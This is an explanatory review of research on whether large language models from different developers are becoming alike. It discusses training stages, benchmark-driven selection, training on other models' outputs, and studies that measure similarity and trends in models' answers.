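# Are language models becoming alike? The effects of benchmark selection and of training on other models' outputs

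## What does it mean for language models to become alike?

Homogenisation is a process by which large language models from different developers come to behave more alike. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to pick a word, most of them eight times. Although the models could choose any English word, 46% of the answers (372 of 816) were "serendipity". Someone who asks three assistants the same question to get different opinions may therefore get similar answers from all three.

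Language models may become alike because developers choose among candidate models by the same benchmark scores, and because they train their models on text that other models wrote. A rival explanation is that the similarity starts earlier, with the large body of human text from which every model first learns. All three explanations depend on details of how a developer makes an assistant.

### How a developer makes an assistant

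The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the models' development in order.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model receives text from web pages, academic papers and code repositories, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then on another 100 billion with a larger share of mathematics, code and question-answering. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might.

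Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on requests paired with example answers until it produces similar answers. One version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million such examples. Next, preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, the model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI describing its own practice in similar terms.

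An answer to a mathematics problem can be scored by checking it against the known solution. Open conversation has no answer key, so the score must come from a substitute for a human reader. One substitute is a reward model, which has learned from human ratings to predict how people would score an answer. Given two letters of apology, it should give the higher score to the one that raters would prefer. Another is an AI judge, a general language model instructed to grade or compare answers, such as two summaries of the same article. Ettinger and colleagues used an AI judge for part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, a widely used test with thousands of multiple-choice questions.

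Training text may itself come from a model. Synthetic data is text that a model wrote or rewrote, such as encyclopedia articles turned into quiz questions. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the teacher's full table of probabilities, but the word now also covers training on the teacher's text alone. Much of the worked reasoning in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Olmo team filtered out examples that mentioned other developers, presumably so that the student would not identify itself as its teacher.

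### Where developers choose by score

At several points in building a model, a developer makes many candidates and keeps a few, starting with the mixture of training text. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models, each on a different mixture of sources, and scored them all on a suite of benchmark tasks. They used the scores to fit a formula that predicts how any mixture would perform, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. It held far more science and software text than the web does. When they used a suite that emphasised coding or mathematics instead, the procedure produced a different mixture. Benchmarks can therefore influence a model before its main training run starts.

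Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different moments or different runs. For the larger Olmo 3, the team ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates (the size of each adjustment), compared the results on its evaluation suite, and put some informal "vibe-test" questions to the best checkpoints. Researchers also select checkpoints. For *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, a study of why models give such uniform answers, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) picked theirs by a reward model's scores, and this selection could itself favour conventional answers.

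The last choice is which version to release. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. The site let a few developers test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Developers also consider human judgement at this point, but they may overrule it. Before an update in April 2025, OpenAI had good results from evaluations and user tests, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update, withdrew it, and afterwards called the launch "the wrong call".

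### Repetition, similarity and shared errors

"Alike" can mean several things that need to be measured separately. Within-model repetition is when one model gives similar answers each time it receives the same question, while cross-model similarity is when different models give similar answers to it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two and finds both.

A model can be repetitive without giving the same answers as other models. If model A always answers "oak" when asked for a tree and model B always answers "birch", each is as repetitive as a model can be, but the two never agree. In Parikh's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while the usual answer among the other models was "cheddar".

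Two models cannot agree often unless each also repeats itself. Let R(A) be the chance that two answers from model A match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all its possible answers. Let R(B) be the same for model B, and let S be the chance that an answer from A matches an answer from B. Then S can never exceed √(R(A) × R(B)). Repetition does not imply agreement, however, since for the oak and birch models both values of R are 1 and S is 0. A low S also does not prove that two models differ. If both draw evenly from the same ten trees, their habits are identical, yet R(A), R(B) and S are all 0.1. A low S shows a difference only if each model matches itself more often than it matches the other.

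Exact matching works for single words, but for longer answers researchers mostly use embedding similarity. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is near 1 for texts close in topic and meaning. For randomly paired answers, Jiang and colleagues got values between 0.1 and 0.2. The measure mainly reflects content, or what an answer says. Two answers may also share their form, which covers wording, length, layout, opening and closing, and they may share one without the other.

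A third way for models to be alike is to make the same errors. Two good models will agree on most exam questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models the average was about 60%. Blind guessing among three wrong options would give one third, but that is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Shared errors also make combining models less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen was right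 on 98.4% of the questions. Part of that shortfall may come from weak models outvoting a strong one, but the extra models clearly added less than their number suggests.

Models can become alike in any of these ways without losing quality. Their output can be indistinguishable and still be accurate and well written. A separate term, model collapse, refers to the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when successive generations of models train on generated text.

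The worry that many decisions may rest on one system is older than chatbots. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants, to describe many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They showed that this can cause harm even without a sudden failure. Suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one person using the same fairly accurate ranking. The second firm must take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already shaped the first firm's choice, whereas a ranking of its own would have assessed the candidates independently. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, yet both would do better if both relied on less accurate but independent human evaluators.

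*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term "monoculture" to include systems that are merely similar because they share components. It divides how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen if the failures were independent. For example, if two employers each reject half of all applicants, independent decisions would leave a quarter rejected by both. If 40% are rejected by both, the ratio is 1.6. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, but sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how the developer adapted it. Researchers still use the term, for example in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

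### Two proposed causes and a rival

Selection can make models more alike even when their developers have not seen each other's work. For example, two companies might each train twenty versions of an assistant. Some versions answer in paragraphs and some in lists, and the AI judge that both companies use gives lists slightly higher marks. Each company keeps its top scorer, which is more likely to write lists, so the two released models resemble each other more than two versions picked at random would. If the companies reuse the winning recipe for the next generation, the variety shrinks again. This effect requires that the candidates differ in the trait, that the trait goes with a higher score, and that the companies' scores agree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares training to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers,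 customers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. A score can also act more directly when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where it influences the model at every training step.

Training on other models' outputs can make models alike without any contest between them. A company might fine-tune its model on answers from another company's assistant, or collect web pages where people have posted those answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce similar answers, including the words and layouts that assistant often uses and the mistakes it makes. If a third company trains on the same assistant's answers, its model will resemble the second company's, though neither was trained on the other's outputs. Hammond and colleagues list training on other models' outputs among the factors that could make failures correlate across AI systems,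 along with the small number of underlying models and the overlap in their training data.

A rival account holds that models are already alike before benchmark selection or training on other models' outputs begins. Developers gather much the same public text and train their models on the same objective, predicting the next token. People often compare time to a river, for example, and any model that predicts human writing well must reflect this. Post-training then teaches the model to give one direct answer, so it gives the most likely one nearly every time. Fortier and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a convergence that pretraining has already produced. However, in their preliminary analysis, frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which answers models converge on.

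### What each explanation predicts

| | Selection by common scores | Training on other models' outputs | Common pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where likeness appears | Among released versions, more than among discarded ones | From the stage at which the generated text enters | Already in base models |
| Which traits converge | Those that raise the score | Any habit of the teacher, useful or useless | Answers that human text makes likely |
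| Which models are closest | Those whose developers use the same scores | Those with the same teacher | Those with the most human text in common |
| What would reduce it | Different scores | Removing the generated text | Different human text, or a different objective |

Selection, the first column, does not easily explain "serendipity". Benchmarks reward correct answers, and no answer to "pick a word" is more correct than another, so selection can explain the word only if judges or raters happen to like it, or if it comes along with something else they like. Useless habits are better evidence for a common teacher, but we would also expect them if some part of the web had given every base model the same leaning.

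Several findings that look decisive are consistent with more than one explanation. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already highly uniform after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. That counts against reward scores as the origin. But, as they point out, the fine-tuning data may have introduced the uniformity, or fine-tuning may have uncovered uniformity already present in the base model. Examining the base model does not fully settle the question, because recent web text contains a good deal of chatbot writing, from which the base model may have learned a chatbot's habits. Base models trained before such writing spread make a cleaner test. Selection also affects pretraining, because developers use benchmark scores to choose the mix of text.

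The three causes may also reinforce one another, with pretraining giving models a tendency, imitation copying it from model to model, and selection keeping the models that have it. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant, which is possible with open models such as Olmo 3. The companies behind the commercial assistants that most people use publish neither the training text nor the versions they rejected. Jiang and colleagues suspected that shared data sources or synthetic text caused the similarity they measured, but they could not confirm it.

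## How alike are current models, and is the likeness growing?

Much of the recent debate starts from measurements by Jiang and colleagues, who gave more than seventy models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a motto for a self-help page. They chose the requests from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness, and the team computed the embedding similarity of the answers. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

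Each model repeated itself heavily. When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. The average was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

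Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. In the latest revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues add that the low scores of randomly paired answers only show the scale and are not a matched baseline for answers to the same request.

### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

Two answers to the same request resemble each other even if the models have not converged, because they share a topic and language and usually have much the same length and tone. If one writer compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief, the ideas differ, but the embeddings will be close because both texts are short English sentences that liken time to something. A similarity score of 0.75 could therefore come from two answers that express the same idea or from two that express different ones.

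Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried to find out how much of the similarity comes from the request alone. They used the answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues' data. Pairs of answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a prediction of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, had a median similarity of 0.11, and only one such pair in 2,000 reached 0.8. But answers that keep to the same topic would be more similar than these pairs, whether people or models wrote them.

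The team then measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, using two methods to find such pairs. For 50 requests, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the team paired answers from different groups. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each and labelled the main idea of every answer from the text alone. The median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. The share of pairs above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity in the debate, was 32% by the first method and 20% by the second. The lowest averages that Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore about as high as the similarity between two answers with different ideas, and much of what looked like convergence comes from answering the same request.

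Same-request pairs still pass the 0.8 threshold more often than different-idea pairs do. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs passed, which is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs when ideas are identified by the clusters and 3.1 times when they are identified by the labels. However, the 61.2% comes from a test that compared each model's answers with its own other answers, so the excess is direct evidence of repetition within models and only indirect evidence of similarity between them. It is also unclear how large an excess to expect, because some people asked for a metaphor about time would also choose the same idea, and pairs of human answers would therefore pass the threshold more often than different-idea pairs do.

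The baseline could also be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues built it from models' answers, so if all models write in a common style, that style also raises the similarity of the different-idea pairs, and the comparison understates how alike the models are. They found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topic isn't shared, since answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. Testing whether style matters more within a topic would require human answers.

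The metaphor about time is the best-known example in this dispute. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". (The latest revision calls them "visually prominent regions" of the plot.) Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 2,150 answers from the 43 models, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. In a fresh sample from fifteen more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river's share was 80.5%. Under this test the second group more or less disappears, but most answers still share one idea. The choice of time as a topic also favoured finding similarity, since by most of the team's measures it was among the three least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

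Even 90% does not prove that models are unusually alike. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that these came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable, as in a random draw. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models, but here too nobody has worked out what number 25 independent writers would produce.

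### One-word answers, and a comparison with people

Exact matching avoids the problem of the shared topic. "Oak" and "birch" are close in meaning, but they are different answers to a request for a tree. Parikh used 96 requests of this kind, most of them naming an everyday category, and scored each model by how surprising its answers are given what all the other models say. For an answer *a*, the surprisal in bits is

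s(a) = −log₂ [ (c + 1) / (n + V) ]

where *c* is the number of times other models gave that answer, *n* is the total number of answers from other models, and *V* is the number of distinct answers in the pool. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

For example, the request to pick any word drew 122 distinct words. A model that said "serendipity" all eight times scores −log₂(365/930), or about 1.35 bits, for each answer, because the other models gave that word in 364 of their 808 answers. A word that no other model chose would score −log₂(1/930), or about 9.86 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

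A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00 bit. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30, and the next highest was 3.68. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it. Heavily post-trained assistants from the large companies are at the bottom of the ranking, while models with light post-training or a distinct persona are mostly at the top.

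In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers from all models. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. The leading answer made up 58% of answers in the median category and 23% in the least concentrated one, virtues, where it was honesty. When models did not give the leading answer, they often agreed on the second. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Oak was just as dominant when Parikh let the models answer at any length, so the one-word limit does not explain the agreement. The limit did affect names. Models usually chose Picasso as their painter when limited to one word, and most often Vincent van Gogh when not.

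Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, using published records of the first example that US undergraduates gave around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries, because 66% of students named their own, the United States, which models almost never chose.

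The two procedures differ in ways that could affect the comparison. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh took the first. Each student also counted once, while each model counted eight times. To correct for this unequal counting, Parikh gave every model a single vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The gap did not shrink, with the leading answer taking 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. A more varied group than American students would probably have spread its answers further. However, the twenty categories have more obvious examples than most of the 96, so the 69% overstates how concentrated models are in general.

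Models also resemble one another in their longer answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. In one test, participants list unusual uses for a common object such as a fork. The average distance between two participants' answers (1 minus the embedding similarity) was 0.459 for models and 0.738 for people. The distances were 0.534 for models and 0.835 for people in a test that asks for a chain of associations, and 0.665 and 0.819 in one that asks for a list of unrelated words. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's.

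Part of the gap in the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only single-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14. The finding also appears in the journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026). They also found that, on this test, five of Meta's Llama models were not significantly more alike than models from different companies.

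To find when in training models move towards the common answers, Parikh also put the 96 requests to public checkpoints from each stage of two Olmo models and Tülu 3, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest Olmo model's score fell from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning lowered it only slightly more, to 2.18 and then 2.15. In Tülu 3, the later stages moved the model slightly away from the common answers. The large Olmo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time and the final model 2%.

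The drop at fine-tuning probably exaggerates how much the model's ranking of answers changed. Some of the drop comes from the model learning to answer a request at all, and base models already ranked the common answers highly. The same institute built all three models, so the pattern may be specific to its methods.

### Content and form

Single words cannot show whether models also write alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared longer answers on 25 measures, from general meaning to the use of lists and stock closing phrases. To check what embedding similarity captures, they first had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for meaning and form separately. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was too weak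 to distinguish from chance. In one example, the embedding similarity was 0.852, but the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. A measure that matches the two answers sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning, 0.61.

For the main comparison, the team put questions from Jiang and colleagues' collection to 18 models. They removed instructions about style, such as a demand for bullet points, and kept 279 questions with at least 30 usable answers from every model. On each measure they calculated three average distances: between two answers from the same model to the same question (D_intra), between answers from different models to the same question (D_inter), and between random answers drawn from all questions and models (D_random). They combined these into one score:

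N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if answers from two models are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs of answers. For embeddings, the average distance is 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91 (0.905 before rounding the distances). For opening phrases, N is (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068), or about 0.11 (0.115 before rounding).

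| Measure | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence match | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
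| Closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

By this score, models share content much more than form. They make similar points in different words, and each has its own way of starting and ending an answer. The two ends of the table should be interpreted carefully, though, because D_random means something different at each.

For embeddings, random pairs are far apart mainly because they answer different questions, which is the weak comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The high N shows that changing the model matters much less than changing the subject. For opening phrases, by contrast, N will be near 0 whether the models differ a little or a lot. A model tends to open its answers the same way whatever the question, and 17 out of 18 random pairs come from two different models, so D_random is bound to be close to D_inter. Qiu and colleagues note that random pairs are not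 a strict upper limit for measures of this kind, and they treat N as a ranking.

The unprocessed distances support the same conclusion without this problem. Two answers to the same question differ in their stock opening about 7% of the time when they come from the same model. When they come from different models, they differ 32% of the time, nearly five times as often. The ratio is also about five for headings, but it is 1.7 for whole-answer embeddings and 1.2 for the sentence-by-sentence match. A reader could therefore often tell two assistants apart by their style and still get much the same advice from both.

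Qiu and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, their use of headings and their opening and closing phrases became less alike. Parikh found little change in one-word answers at the preference stage, so preference optimisation may make models more alike mainly in how they develop longer answers.

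### Is the likeness growing?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, collected answers from 68 models that twelve providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten objects and answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, once each. The team grouped the models into nine successive periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period. For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the 100 requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

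Providers with many models could have dominated these averages, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from every provider in every period. The trend was downward every time for both sets of requests. The trend is less certain at its start, because few models date from 2023 and those few influence the slope most.

Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion after comparing fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download), one from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures, and increased on 14 of those. Differences in closing phrases rose by 169%, in opening phrases by 85% and in richness of vocabulary by 78%. But models became more alike in how much they use lists and how they divide text into paragraphs. Individual models also became more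 repetitive. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them.

Parikh tested whether the one-word answers of six large providers' models became more conventional with later releases. When flagships were compared only with flagships and small models only with small ones, the correlation within a provider's models between release order and surprisal, which is lower for more conventional answers, was −0.12. A correlation that small could easily be chance. It was −0.27 when all of a provider's models were compared together, but providers release both large flagships and small, fast models, and the mix changes over time. The direction of change also differed between providers. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved away from the common answers after Claude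 Opus 4.5 had reached the lowest surprisal of all.

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the trend | 68 from 12 providers | 15 from 5 open-weight families | 58 from 6 providers |
| What they compare | Embeddings of whole answers | 25 measures of content and form | Exact one-word answers |
| Each model's reference group | Other providers' models from the same period | Other families' models from the same year | All other models, of any age |
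| Result | Distance falls | Distance rises on 14 of 21 changing measures | No general trend once model size and tier are comparable |

The first two studies agree on the measure they share. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the embedding distance between models also fell, by 10% from 2024 to 2026. The rise appears on the other measures, including the sentence-by-sentence match, where the distance grew by 9.6%. Whole answers can move closer while their sentences match less. Suppose two older models are asked for help with a trip to Lisbon, and one writes an itinerary while the other writes a few general tips. Two newer models might both write a full itinerary but recommend different museums and restaurants. Their answers would be closer in overall meaning, but few of their sentences would match. Length may also contribute, since differences in length between models grew by 31.5%, and a long answer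 has many sentences that a short one cannot match.

A falling distance between models does not have to mean that they are moving towards each other. If D(A,B) is the average embedding distance between an answer from model A and an answer from model B to the same request, then

D(A,B) = ½ [D(A,A) + D(B,B)] + ½ |μ_A − μ_B|²

where D(A,A) is the average distance between two of A's own answers, and μ_A is the average of A's embeddings, each scaled to length 1. The first term is the models' own variation and the second is the gap between their typical answers. For the 18 current models that Qiu and colleagues compared, the average distance of 0.176 consists of 0.101 from the first term and 0.075 from the second. More than half of the distance between two models is therefore variation that each would show alone. If models only became more repetitive, the distance between them would fall even though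 their typical answers stayed equally far apart.

Patel and colleagues took one answer per request from each model, so their data cannot separate the two terms. Growing repetition, which Qiu and colleagues found on most measures, could account for part of the fall. Surprisal has the same weakness, because a model that varies its answers more will give rare ones more often. But when the distance within models falls and the distance between them rises, their typical outputs must have become less alike. This happened with the use of common and rare words, where the distance within models fell from 0.097 to 0.080 and that between them rose from 0.138 to 0.183.

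The results also depend on which models are compared. Patel and colleagues balanced the providers but not the sizes of the models, and Parikh's result shows that a trend can weaken a great deal once size and tier are comparable. Qiu and colleagues picked models of similar size where they could, but had only five per year, so one family that changed its style would affect four of the ten pairs. Their significance test accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of families. Their count of 14 out of 21 also depends on which measures they included, several of which overlap.

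*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares the grammar of models from 2023 and 2025 and finds a narrower range of constructions within the newer ones. It links this narrowing to the newer models' avoidance of specifics such as names, dates and measurements. The older models wrote more like people in this respect. Answers with fewer specifics would also tend to have more similar embeddings, which might explain some of the convergence in general meaning.

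Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that variety increased instead. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into separate factual claims and estimated how many different claims each model makes about a topic, giving less weight to claims that it rarely makes. The number rose over successive releases in three of four model families, all but Qwen, though every model remained below what a web search returns. This result is compatible with the growing repetition that Qiu and colleagues measured, because Wright and colleagues worded each request in 200 ways, asking for an essay or an explanation, for example, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same question. A newer model may vary its answers more when the wording changes and still give nearly the same answer whenever the wording is the same.

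The best-supported trend is that whole answers from different models have become closer in general meaning, which Patel et al. and Qiu et al. each found using different models and embedding software. The change is small on everyday requests, and some of it may come from each model's own answers becoming more repetitive. Evidence suggests that wording, openings and closings have become less alike across models, but it comes from five families of open-weight models, and no comparable study covers the largest commercial assistants.

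## Does competing on the same benchmarks make models alike?

Applied to benchmark scores, the selection argument has four steps: developers aim at the same benchmarks, they keep the model versions that score best, a high score requires particular behaviour, and so the versions they keep behave more alike than the ones they discard. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that once many developers use a single ranking as their reference point, their systems may end up making identical choices.

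An earlier form of the argument concerned whole types of model. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) described a feedback loop in which money and researchers go to whatever type leads on the current benchmarks, so that type improves and its rivals fall further behind. Nobody knows, for example, how well Bayesian models would do if they had received as much investment as neural networks. Such a loop could help explain why nearly all language models have the same basic design. To explain why two models of that design would give the same advice or choose the same word, the argument must also include selection among finished or half-finished models.

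### How far selection can narrow a trait

In an example with invented numbers, many developers each train ten candidate models and release the one that scores highest on a common benchmark. The candidates also vary in some trait, such as answer length. The score and the trait are both measured in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1 among all the candidates, and ρ is the correlation between them. The assumptions are that both follow a normal distribution and that every developer's candidates come from the same population.

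The trait then has two parts. One part follows the score and has variance ρ². The other part has nothing to do with the score and has variance 1 − ρ². Choosing the best of ten shrinks only the first part, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution has a variance of about 0.344 instead of 1. Across the released models, the variance of the trait is therefore

V = 1 − ρ² + 0.344ρ²

Selection makes models more alike mainly in traits that correlate strongly with the score. If ρ is 0.9, V is 0.47, and the standard deviation falls by about a third. If ρ is 0.3, V is 0.94, and the standard deviation falls by only 3%. Training more candidates has a limited effect because V can never drop below 1 − ρ², which is 0.91 for the weaker correlation.

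Selection also raises the trait's average. The best of ten scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the trait's average rises by 1.54ρ standard deviations, or 0.46 when ρ is 0.3. All developers' models would then drift towards longer answers, and a reader comparing this year's models with last year's would notice, but the models would still differ from one another almost as much as before.

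The assumption of a common population also matters. Suppose one company's candidates start out writing longer answers than another's. If longer answers always score higher, both companies' answers lengthen by the same amount and the gap remains. The gap closes only if scores are highest at a particular length, because the first company's answers then get shorter and the second's get longer. If the two companies use scores that favour opposite traits, selection makes their models less alike.

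### Do developers aim at the same benchmarks?

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that eleven leading developers named when they announced new models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks in 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, so the premise that developers compete on the same benchmarks looks weak.

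But counting benchmarks gives an obscure test mentioned once the same weight as a widely used one. Developers share a small set of popular benchmarks and report many others that few of their competitors use. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. About three quarters of the announcements named at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. One of these, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in chemistry, physics and biology, was the most popular benchmark among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also found uneven use. It recorded 57 uses of SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, but only 3 of SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark.

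Announcements are also an imperfect record of which benchmarks guide development. Baack and colleagues point out that companies choose the results they announce from larger internal suites, partly to impress customers. A company may track GPQA Diamond every week and never advertise it, or advertise a test that it first ran after training had ended. The published results could therefore understate or overstate how much companies' targets overlap.

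Benchmarks with different names may also measure much the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings, excluding eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or gave unreliable scores. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. If one company selects on reasoning and another on knowledge, they may still favour the same kind of model. The long tail of benchmarks would then make companies' selection criteria look more varied than they are.

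By contrast, two benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked models in quite different orders. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model turns down harmless ones. Companies that worry more about answering harmful requests would select models in the opposite direction from companies that worry more about refusing harmless ones.

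The rankings are limited evidence about selection because Desai and colleagues tested models of very different sizes, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. A very large model beats a very small one at almost everything, and the team did not remove the effect of this general ability. A developer comparing ten versions of one model faces much smaller differences, and two benchmarks that agree about a very large and a very small model may disagree about those ten versions. The finding shows that capability benchmarks share a broad target, but not that they would rank the same candidate first among one developer's versions.

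### Benchmarks and the choice of training text

Benchmark scores also influence which text a model learns from. Developers have used them to set the mixture of sources, as the Olmo team did, and to decide which individual web pages to keep.

One example is DCLM, a widely used collection of web text. Its makers trained a small classifier to tell two sets of "good" text from ordinary web pages. The first set came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The second, OpenHermes-2.5, is a collection of instructions and answers, most of which language models wrote. The team then kept roughly the tenth of web pages that the classifier scored highest. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the team chose these two sets by filtering text with various candidates and comparing the benchmark results of models trained on it. The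 benchmarks therefore indirectly determined the filter, which presumably favours pages that read like a clear answer to a question.

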